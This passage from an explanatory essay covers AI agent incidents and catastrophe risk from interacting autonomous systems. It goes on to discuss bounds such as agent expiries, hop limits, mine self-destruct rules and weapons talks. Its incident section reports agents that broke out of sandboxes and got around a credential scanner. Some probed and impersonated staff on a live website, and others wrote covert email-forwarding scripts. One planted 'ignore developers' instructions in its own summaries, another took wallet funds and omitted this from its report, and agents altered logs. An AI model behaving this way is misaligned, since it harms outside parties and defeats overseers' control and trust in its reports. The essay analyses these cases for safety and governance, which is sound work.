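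A safeguard that cuts break-outs a hundredfold may still be too weak for a large group of agents. If one agent in 100 would break out of its sandbox, then among 20,000 agents, 200 would break out without the safeguard and two with it. Two break-outs are a much smaller problem than 200 if the agents can't communicate. But if either of the two can leave instructions where thousands of others will read them, the outcome may be almost as bad as without the safeguard. To isolate the effect of communication, researchers could repeat the test with the same model and the same unsolvable tasks but no way to share notes, and count how many agents still attack outsiders.

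### What one agent did with more time

A single agent can also go further outside its limits simply because it runs for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, an agent was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the competition's instructions asked for a submission on the public website GitHub, and the agent followed those. Its sandbox blocked the submission, but after about an hour the agent found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its results. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, and a test that ended after 30 minutes would have recorded the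 new model as staying inside the sandbox too.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. This harmed nobody, and the method was a real improvement.

The model also got around a scanner that had blocked it from using a login credential. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result would not be. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

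That rating deserves some caution, because one of the missed actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the agent could stop on that machine. How severe that is depends on what else was running.

### The Epoch AI website

In October, a safety company called Trajectory Labs deliberately put about 40 agents under pressure by asking them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and repeatedly telling them never to stop. The agents went to the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and confirms that they did not reach private data.

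Epoch AI noticed the first event on 20 October and set up a decoy address and a message line for the agents. Epoch AI received 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The group sent more than three requests a second, although each agent averaged only about five a minute. Some messages were presented as coming from Epoch AI employees.

The two organisations then agreed to use a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. The agents had also started a message board in a shared store of software packages. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not verify this. If this is correct, OpenAI's training can't explain this board, and it becomes more likely that stuck agents think of starting one by themselves.

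Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have asked for Epoch AI's consent first. The company suspended its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Because the company chose both the impossible task and the order never to stop, the case shows how agents can respond to that combination but not how often they would face it in ordinary work.

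### A change of course after a summary

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a failure in a training run. An agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the software summarised its history. Such summaries can lose a rule, but *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that this one was accurate and that the agent still began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned.

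On 17 October, an agent that couldn't find a script assumed that a colleague had reset its environment, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. It never ran them. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the case. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as suggesting that the behaviour might come from training models to resist malicious instructions.

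In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Comparing each summary with the original history would probably catch those instructions, but it would not have prevented the November case, where the summary was correct.

### How many incidents there are

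There is no agreed total, partly because people count different things. The Hugging Face attack can count as one incident or as 700 agents that broke their limits. Willison's page has 20 posts about accidental attacks, but several are about the same event. OpenAI's announcement on 16 September covered six incidents, one of which included all 27 summaries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may turn out to be trivial.

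Anthropic's first review is unusually useful because it also counts the runs without incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times in July and found that some agents had targeted real people and organisations. Willison quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions, about one for every six runs.

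The rates differ so much mainly because the test conditions were different. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's agents reached the internet in only some of the tests, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. A rate based on all 141,006 runs may therefore understate how often the agents act outside their limits when they have the opportunity.

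That partner, Irregular, was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its test setups contributed to the incidents that all four companies reported, so those incidents are weaker evidence of a general tendency than four unconnected cases would be.

### Who finds out, and when

Many incidents were found only because someone looked for them. In June an OpenAI agent used test currency from a stranger's digital wallet and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, when it extended its monitoring to old records, according to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's agents after looking for them. A rise in known incidents may therefore partly reflect more searching.

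Companies also decide which incidents to report. Google learned in July that its agents had broken into three companies' systems in May, but did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. It argued that the agents had done no harm and had stopped once they recognised that the companies were real. When Anthropic described more of its agents' activity on 9 October, it did not name the websites involved. The *New York Times* learned from two sources that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

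Outsiders can find traces of agents but may not be able to tell whose agents left them. The research company Transluce reported failed attacks on a Canadian and a US government site, using methods that resembled those linked to OpenAI. 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) notes that Transluce could not attribute the attacks with enough confidence.

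The Hugging Face attack is better documented than most, but getting the details published took time and pressure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Days later, executives at other AI companies were demanding details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full report appeared on 26 August.

METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent records. The records were so numerous and long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read them, and these were often unreliable. Agents had also altered about 7% of the records examined, in small ways. The events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own network were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any important removals are marked. METR acknowledges that it weighed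 the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs address it (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases that involve other companies will take longer. These targets are voluntary, whereas some rules make reporting a legal duty.

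Lawsuits could make the record more or less complete. TecnoAndroid mentions a case against OpenAI, and OpenAI warns that legal obligations can delay publication. A firm that expects to defend its account in court has a reason to write less. But a court can order it to hand over documents, and internal emails are the reason the Knight Capital accident is so well understood.

### Which cases needed many agents or long running

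The incidents differ in whether one agent on a short task could have caused them:

| Case | Needed many agents? | Needed long running? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, at the scale it reached | Yes, notes accumulated over days |
| Posts on the German wiki | Yes | Yes, the exchange lasted weeks |
| Public submission on GitHub | No | About an hour |
| Epoch AI website | Only for the shared notes | No, a few hours were enough |
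| Scripts to copy emails | No | Long enough to need a summary |
| Stranger's digital wallet | No | Apparently not |
| Break-ins by Anthropic, Meta and Google models | No | Apparently not |
| Visa applications | No | Apparently not |

Several accounts or names may belong to a single agent. In AISI's most serious case, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created a second account to vouch for its own work. The attempt lasted more than a day and failed.

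The break-ins that took few agents and little time are closer to ordinary faults. Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but checking the connection before the test would have shown that this was false. None of the later incidents caused significant damage either, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

A single agent could have done some parts of the Hugging Face attack, such as finding login details that were already public. But the unfinished research, the assigned jobs and the "GO" message came from other agents, so a test of one agent with an empty package store would not have included them.

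## Arguments about catastrophe from interacting systems

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the companies could repair the damage. A catastrophe would have to harm a very large number of people and either spread too fast to stop or last too long to repair. No known interaction between autonomous systems has caused such harm. People who think this is possible argue from smaller accidents, mathematical models and analogies.

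### Weapons that react to each other

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, thinks they could turn a small clash into a war before commanders could stop it. His argument, from Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and a later interview, has four steps:

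1. Militaries adopt faster systems because their rivals do, even if commanders would prefer to keep people involved.
2. Each side hides its programs from the other, so nobody can test in advance how they will interact.
3. When the systems meet, they react to each other faster than commanders can understand and correct them.
4. No outsider can halt both sides, as a stock exchange can halt trading.

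The third step depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. Suppose a faulty launcher fires at a wrong target every 20 seconds and its crew needs five minutes to notice and stop it. The launcher would fire 15 times, and a hundred launchers with the same fault would fire 1,500 times. A crew that had to approve each shot might catch the mistake after the first.

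Some evidence supports the first step. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s, because some missiles arrive too fast for people to respond. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* that participants in a NATO workshop expected computer networks to need defensive agents that react far faster than people.

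The accidents Scharre describes are weaker evidence for the third step. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defence system fired in 11 engagements, two of which shot down friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to occur. People were involved in both decisions, and they regained control before more aircraft were lost. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have destroyed many more. But no enemy system was responding to the Patriots. His main example of competing programs driving each other is the 2010 Flash Crash, which happened in the stock market rather than in combat.

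The argument depends most on the assumption that commanders will let machines make decisions large enough to start or widen a war. A system allowed only to shoot down incoming missiles can make terrible mistakes, but it can't order an attack on an enemy city. Scharre himself thinks large-scale machine combat may be several decades away, and says senior US officers strongly favour keeping people involved. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds that the danger of rapid friendly fire gives militaries a selfish reason to keep people involved.

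*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the US research organisation CNA, rates the real military risk from the dangers people commonly discuss as low. It argues that critics overlook the larger process of planning and approval in which armed forces use weapons. However, CNA judged risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, which are different from escalation between two states.

Unpredictable behaviour doesn't always mean a loss of control. Daniel Trusilo, in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, points out that each drone in a swarm may be hard to predict while the swarm as a whole achieves its objective more reliably. This is reassuring about one side's swarm, but two swarms that each reliably pursue their own objectives could still escalate a fight.

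People can switch the weapons off, but in a battle between two automated forces, whoever does so first is exposed while the other side's weapons continue. Switching off worked for the Patriots because the crews had no reason to keep firing. Stock exchanges avoid the problem by stopping everyone at once, which Scharre notes they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Governments can telephone each other, but they would have to believe what they heard and act on it within minutes.

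Scharre uses the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov as an example to argue for human judgement. In September 1983, a new warning system reported five US missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Petrov thought that a real attack would involve far more than five, and radar operators told him they could see nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. The case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not that Petrov prevented a war, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

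### War games with language models

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a modern language model might know enough about the stakes to reason as Petrov did. Researchers have begun to put such models in command of simulated countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight agents each run an invented country. All the agents in a game used the same model, and the researchers tested five models. Every model escalated in ways that were difficult to predict, and in rare cases agents launched nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his 21 games.

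That figure is weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne chose the crises and offered nuclear weapons as an option, so the models may have been acting out a story, as the agents with an arson tool in Emergence World may have been. The results also depended on the set-up, with GPT-5.2 fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

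*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. This comparison is better evidence than a count of simulated launches because it separates the models' behaviour from the effect of the game.

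None of these experiments tests Scharre's claim about speed. The models took turns, and a human adviser could have read every message before the next move. The experiments are more relevant to a leader who asks a language model for advice than to weapons that fire on each other within seconds.

### Failures that pass between networks

A harm can also grow because systems depend on each other. Power stations need computers for control, and those computers run on electricity from the power stations. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents a simple model of such mutual dependence.

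In one model, two networks, A and B, have the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it is cut off from the large connected part of its own network, on the assumption that small fragments can't function. When some nodes in A fail, their partners in B fail too. This cuts other nodes in B off from the large part, their partners in A then fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

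For two large networks with random links, the final working share S satisfies

S = p(1 − e⁻ᵏˢ)²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k is the average number of links per node. The term in brackets is the chance that a node connects to the large working part of one network. It is squared because the node has to be connected in both networks. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

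Suppose k is 4. If 38% of the nodes in a single network fail, about 55% of the network keeps working, and if 39% fail, about 54% does. In the coupled networks, a 38% failure leaves about 37% working, but a 39% failure eventually leaves almost nothing.

The collapse is abrupt because a small working part of the coupled pair can't sustain itself. If only 5% of nodes still work and nodes have four links on average, a node has about an 18% chance of connecting to a working one in one network, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in both, so the working part shrinks further. A single network can decline gradually to a small remnant, while the coupled pair has either a large working part or none.

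Buldyrev and colleagues found that the coupled networks collapse when p, the fraction of nodes remaining, falls below about 2.46/k, where k is the average number of links per node. The threshold for a single network is 1/k. If nodes average 2.5 links, losing 2% of them destroys the coupled pair, while a single network survives until it has lost 60%. Highly connected nodes protect a single network from random failures, but they protect coupled networks less because they may depend on poorly connected partners.

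An operator might also mistake a slowing cascade for one that is ending. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in a preprint with the same title, showed that a cascade takes many more rounds when the initial damage is only just enough to cause collapse. The extra rounds give people more time to step in, but the losses per round shrink at first and later grow again.

### Whether the coupling has to be dangerous

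The model assumes that a failure always disables the partner node and that nobody repairs anything. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated it with the blackout that hit much of Italy in September 2003, using the real locations of power stations and internet servers. They assumed each server was linked to its nearest power station, so their map shows only how a cascade could have spread. Unlike in the model, power returned across Italy within about a day.

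Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish power grid using more realistic assumptions. They disabled 5% of its 2,383 nodes at random. When a power line fails, electricity takes other routes and can overload lines far away. The researchers added a communication network that could detect overloaded lines and reduce the load on them.

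More links between the two networks then made the grid safer, even when a loss of power could disable part of the communication network. Links were harmful only in the version where power equipment shut down as soon as it lost communication, which engineers try to avoid. Batteries and equipment that can run without instructions therefore weaken the argument considerably, as does good control after a failure. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) simulated a method of redistributing power that came close to the best possible result in many scenarios.

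Autonomous systems add links that may not have such protection. Waymo's cars, for example, depended on remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues expect separately owned agents to share roads and power grids, and warn that the agents' conflicting goals could cause failures across society. They assert this in a position paper without demonstrating it. As a remedy, they propose letting agents adjust their own goals as conditions change, but this would create a new source of drift.

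Past cascades usually ended with repair, and most prices recovered within minutes of the Flash Crash. To become a catastrophe, a cascade would probably also have to disable the means of repair. Engineers need electricity and phones to restart a power grid. If an automated system also schedules the crews and orders the parts, its failure could extend a one-day outage to weeks. How likely this is depends on how many of those services people can run by hand, a factor that Buldyrev's model leaves out.

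### Useful firms and a harmful economy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower route to catastrophe in 2021. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause.

In one story, companies automate their work and then their management, because automated competitors are faster and cheaper. The companies increasingly trade with each other, until they can supply all of one another's needs. Customers get cheap goods and shareholders get profits, so they have little reason to object. Eventually people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down.

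Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts", as Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes him. For example, if one firm stops taking part for moral reasons, another takes over its customers and the outcome hardly changes. Critch considers wars and economies fairly obvious examples of such processes. He claims only that at least a few of them could threaten human existence.

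A firm can serve its own shareholders at everyone else's expense. It is therefore too quick to reply that a firm that destroys the water its shareholders drink must be failing to serve them, so the fault is in that firm and no theory of interaction is necessary. Suppose a process earns a firm $10 million and causes $100 million of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Each of the firm's 1,000 shareholders gains $10,000 and loses little more than a cent. If thousands of firms do the same, people as a whole lose ten times what they gain, but no firm's shareholders would benefit if their firm alone stopped.

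Rival firms might restrain each other, since one could win customers by selling cleaner water. Competition works well when buyers can see the harm and pay to avoid it, but it does little about harm that falls mostly on people who are neither buying nor selling.

Governments normally deal with such costs, so Critch's argument depends most on the premise that they would be unable to. Their record is mixed. Chemists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Governments also signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions are now well above their 1992 level. The ozone problem was easier partly because substitutes were available and relatively few companies made the chemicals. An economy of automated firms would be more like the climate case if everyone depended on it. Neither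 case involved firms that could operate without any people, and there is no direct evidence about how a government would fare against such firms.

### A gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from firms to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, institutions will replace people one role at a time. People will then lose their wages and much of their power to bargain, strike or refuse orders.

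The changes would reinforce each other. For example, a government that collects most of its tax from automated firms has a reason to favour those firms over its citizens. The firms can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes it harder for citizens to vote for a different policy. Kulveit and colleagues think that people's loss of influence could become permanent, and would then be a catastrophe even if no AI system tried to take power.

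This argument depends on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

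Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs to tax ordinary workers. But oil doesn't replace police officers, teachers or soldiers, so even a rich oil state needs many people to cooperate. AI might remove that need too, which makes the oil countries too mild a test of whether institutions would survive AI.

Another objection is that people would notice such a slow change long before it was complete. Falling wages and weaker public services are hard to hide, and voters could demand higher taxes on automated firms or a share in owning them. That makes this scenario easier to prevent than a war that starts in minutes, provided people act while their votes and labour still matter. But noticing would not be enough if each country feared falling behind others that automated faster. It is also hard to predict which loss of influence would be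 the last one people could reverse.

### How confident the assessments are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, and that interaction between agents can add new failures. It concludes that current systems show early signs of the capabilities needed for a general loss of control, but not enough to cause one, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The report appeared in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack is evidence that large groups of agents can coordinate without permission, but it is little evidence of whether they could do lasting damage to a society.

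Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote an essay about interacting agents. They describe two states that deploy agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive methods get it further, and the defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Without human oversight, each could push the other towards attacks with real consequences.

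The SIPRI researchers call it "highly likely" that someone will deliberately try to exploit communication between agents. They say only that accidents "could" or "may" happen. Their evidence for accidents is mixed. The Flash Crash and experiments on social conventions involve interaction, but their example of a Claude model attempting blackmail comes from tests of one company's agent and is weak evidence about groups. They still call for urgent action because they think safety measures are harder to add once a technology is in wide use. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it doesn't make the scenarios more likely.

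They also suggest that unexpected behaviour may be containable among a few agents with separate tasks, but much harder to contain across many sets of systems. Who owns the agents probably matters as much as how many there are, since OpenAI could stop all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no single company could have done so if the agents had had different owners.

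## Limits on time, place and quantity set in advance

An owner can limit an agent before switching it on, so that nobody has to notice the harm first or agree on who should stop it. The owner doesn't need to foresee what the agent will do wrong either. Suppose a company runs 50 purchasing agents. Each can make up to 30 purchases an hour, spend up to $20 on each purchase and run for eight hours. The most they can spend is

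50 × 30 × 8 × $20 = $240,000

This calculation uses no probabilities. The total is the same whether the agents misread a price, get into a loop with a supplier's program or all copy one another's mistake. But a failure rate from testing applies only under the conditions of the test.

The company has to limit all four numbers, and something other than the agent has to enforce the limits. If the software starts new agents whenever there is more work, the number of agents has no ceiling, and neither does the total. The limits also cover only what is counted, so an agent could stay within its budget and still buy a $20 part that wrecks an expensive machine.

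### Packets that expire

The internet carries data in small packets, which machines called routers pass along one step, or hop, at a time. If two routers are each set to send a packet to the other, the packet could go back and forth forever. To prevent this, every packet carries a number called the time to live or hop limit. Each router subtracts one from it and discards the packet if the result is zero. The number can't exceed 255, and many computers start it at 64. Most packets arrive in fewer than 30 hops, so the limit rarely affects normal traffic.

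A router can apply a hop limit without knowing that a loop exists or which machine caused it. Ethernet, which connects computers within a building, has no hop limit, so engineers rely on software that finds loops and shuts down the spare connections. In November 2002 that method failed at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and staff had to work on paper for several days.

Loops can still cause harm despite the hop limit. A packet that starts at 255 can cross the connection between two misconfigured routers about 250 times, which can overload the connection. The limit also applies to each packet separately. A hop limit would never stop two out-of-office programs from replying to each other, because each reply is a new message with a fresh count.

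### An expiry for agents

In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain proposed a similar limit for AI agents. After a certain number of steps, an agent would pause until a person restarted it. He was worried about agents that people set up and then forget, such as one that keeps running because someone paid for ten years of computing and then lost interest. Some kinds of agent could have more steps than others, but the number remaining would be visible, so a website could be wary of an agent with a million left.

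Zittrain also wanted agents' network traffic to carry a label showing that it came from an agent and giving a way to reach the person or program behind it. He compared this to a car's license plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without making the owner's name public. To encourage owners to use labels, the law could cap how much they would have to pay if a labelled agent caused harm. Once most agents had labels, a pizza shop that received an unlabelled order for a thousand pizzas would have reason to question it.

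The cap weakens an owner's reason to prevent the very largest harms. The expiry is also harder to enforce than a hop limit. Routers belong to many organisations, and each one reduces the count whatever the sender wants. An agent's owner, however, usually controls the software that counts its steps, and a "step" could be anything from reading a line of text to transferring money. The expiry would therefore help an owner who forgets an agent, but not restrain one who sets the limit at a billion. Owners could also come to restart agents as a matter of routine. Zittrain himself observed that people grant apps whatever permissions they request without thinking.

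Having other services enforce the expiry would be closer to the internet's method. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, whose permission system is based on OAuth. OAuth lets a service give a program limited access to an account and end that access after a set time, such as an hour. The agent can't extend that time by itself, but many services let programs renew their access automatically, and then the expiry doesn't prompt anyone to check. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists identifiers for agents alongside human approval, monitoring and ways to shut agents down, and argues that a combination of measures is necessary.

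### Mines that destroy themselves

Among machines that act without a person, landmines have the longest record of time limits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, counts mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A sensor sets them off, and nobody decides at that moment whether they should explode. In 1907 governments agreed that certain sea mines had to become harmless once the people who laid them lost control of them.

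The main rule for landmines is in the 1996 *Amended Protocol II* to the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The rule covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

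The second figure comes from multiplying two failure rates. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves and the backup fails in 1% of those, the share that still works is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Out of 10,000 mines, the treaty allows up to 1,000 to be unexploded after 30 days, but only 10 to still work after 120 days. If the first safeguard fails in 1,000 mines, the backup can fail in only 1% of those 1,000. If it instead fails in 1% of all 10,000 mines, and the first safeguard has also failed in each of them, 100 mines will still work. The treaty avoids this problem by limiting the share of mines in which both safeguards fail.

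The usual backup for a mine's self-destruct mechanism is a battery that runs down. This is a good choice because a battery runs down without anything having to work, whereas self-destruction requires a working timer and detonator. An agent's permission that lapses unless somebody renews it has the same advantage over an instruction to stop on a set date.

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors found nearly 2,000 that had not exploded. That is at least 1.7% of the total, well above the failure rate that the US military reported from its tests but well within the treaty's 10% limit. A mine with a dead battery looks the same as a live one, so the count doesn't show how many could still have killed someone, and clearance teams have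 to treat every unexploded mine as dangerous.

The cost of clearing mines often falls on someone other than those who laid them. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains that the government controlling the territory is responsible for clearing it. The protocol also has large gaps. Mines that soldiers lay by hand inside marked areas don't have to destroy themselves, and countries could delay applying the self-destruct rule to older mines for up to nine years.

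Most governments decided that time limits were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The treaty's preamble, reprinted in National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, cites the hundreds of people, mostly civilians, whom mines were killing or maiming every week. A 30-day limit does not protect someone who steps on a mine on the third day, and an army can scatter new mines every month. A ban is also easier to check because any anti-personnel mine violates it, while an inspector would have to take a mine apart to see whether its timer works.

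The United States, which never joined the ban, argued that long-lasting mines were the real humanitarian problem. The argument is serious because mines without timers caused most of the suffering that led to the treaty. However, the ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in victims. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left after fighting fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, though they have risen again since. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to the fall, so the figures can't show how well a worldwide time limit would have worked instead. The ban is also insecure, because Russia and China never joined and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left since December 2025.

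### Where driverless cars may go

Limiting where a system operates can keep it in surroundings that its designers have studied. Driverless taxis operate within an "operational design domain", which specifies the streets, speeds and weather allowed. In California, the state must approve this domain. A company can map every junction in its area and test there before it carries passengers.

The safety record within these areas is good, at least for Waymo. A study by the company's researchers covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The study can't separate the effect of restricting the area from the effect of the cars' driving.

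Such limits do not determine how a car behaves after a collision, as an accident involving a rival company, Cruise, showed. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the state told Cruise to halve its fleet, with no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The car was in its approved area, and a smaller fleet only reduces how often such an accident can happen. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

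Conditions inside an area can also change while its borders stay the same. The Waymo cars that blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut were on roads where they were allowed to drive, but the traffic lights no longer worked. An owner can limit conditions as well as streets, for example by sending cars to park once a certain number of signals are dark. Such limits only cover conditions that someone has thought of, so they lose part of the advantage of a bound.

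### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross's earlier statement, *Autonomous weapons*, recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of use so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The law of war requires her to judge whether the attack could harm civilians, but her judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

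The ICRC argues that changes on the ground become more likely and more serious as a weapon operates over a larger area and for longer. Suppose one weapon searches a square kilometre for 10 minutes and another searches 100 square kilometres for 10 hours. The second covers 100 times the area for 60 times as long, so it will encounter about 6,000 times as many civilians if they are equally likely to pass through any part of the area at any time. A commander can watch one square kilometre for 10 minutes, but probably can't watch 100 square kilometres for 10 hours.

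Armed forces already accept many such limits in practice. According to the same paper, they generally aim autonomous weapons at objects such as missiles and radars, mostly in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The Red Cross also wants to ban weapons that target people directly and weapons whose effects their users can't predict, which would probably include some that use machine learning and some swarms. For the weapons it would still allow, it doesn't accept a self-deactivation device as a substitute for other precautions.

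A December 2025 draft from a UN group of government experts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should control a weapon's effects by limiting its types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, among other measures. It adds that a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly, for example by learning as it operates, without a person's involvement. That would address a basic weakness of time and area limits, which are only useful if the weapon is still doing what its commander approved.

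The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Turkey had already said that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

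Campaigners wanted the CCW's members to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November the members instead gave themselves two years to develop an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying a binding agreement is still possible. Every member had to consent to the decision, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result.

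Governments that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines. A News reports that 163 states voted for negotiations in October. But a treaty without the countries that make the most advanced weapons would not limit the encounters between rival systems that Scharre fears.

### Halting a market

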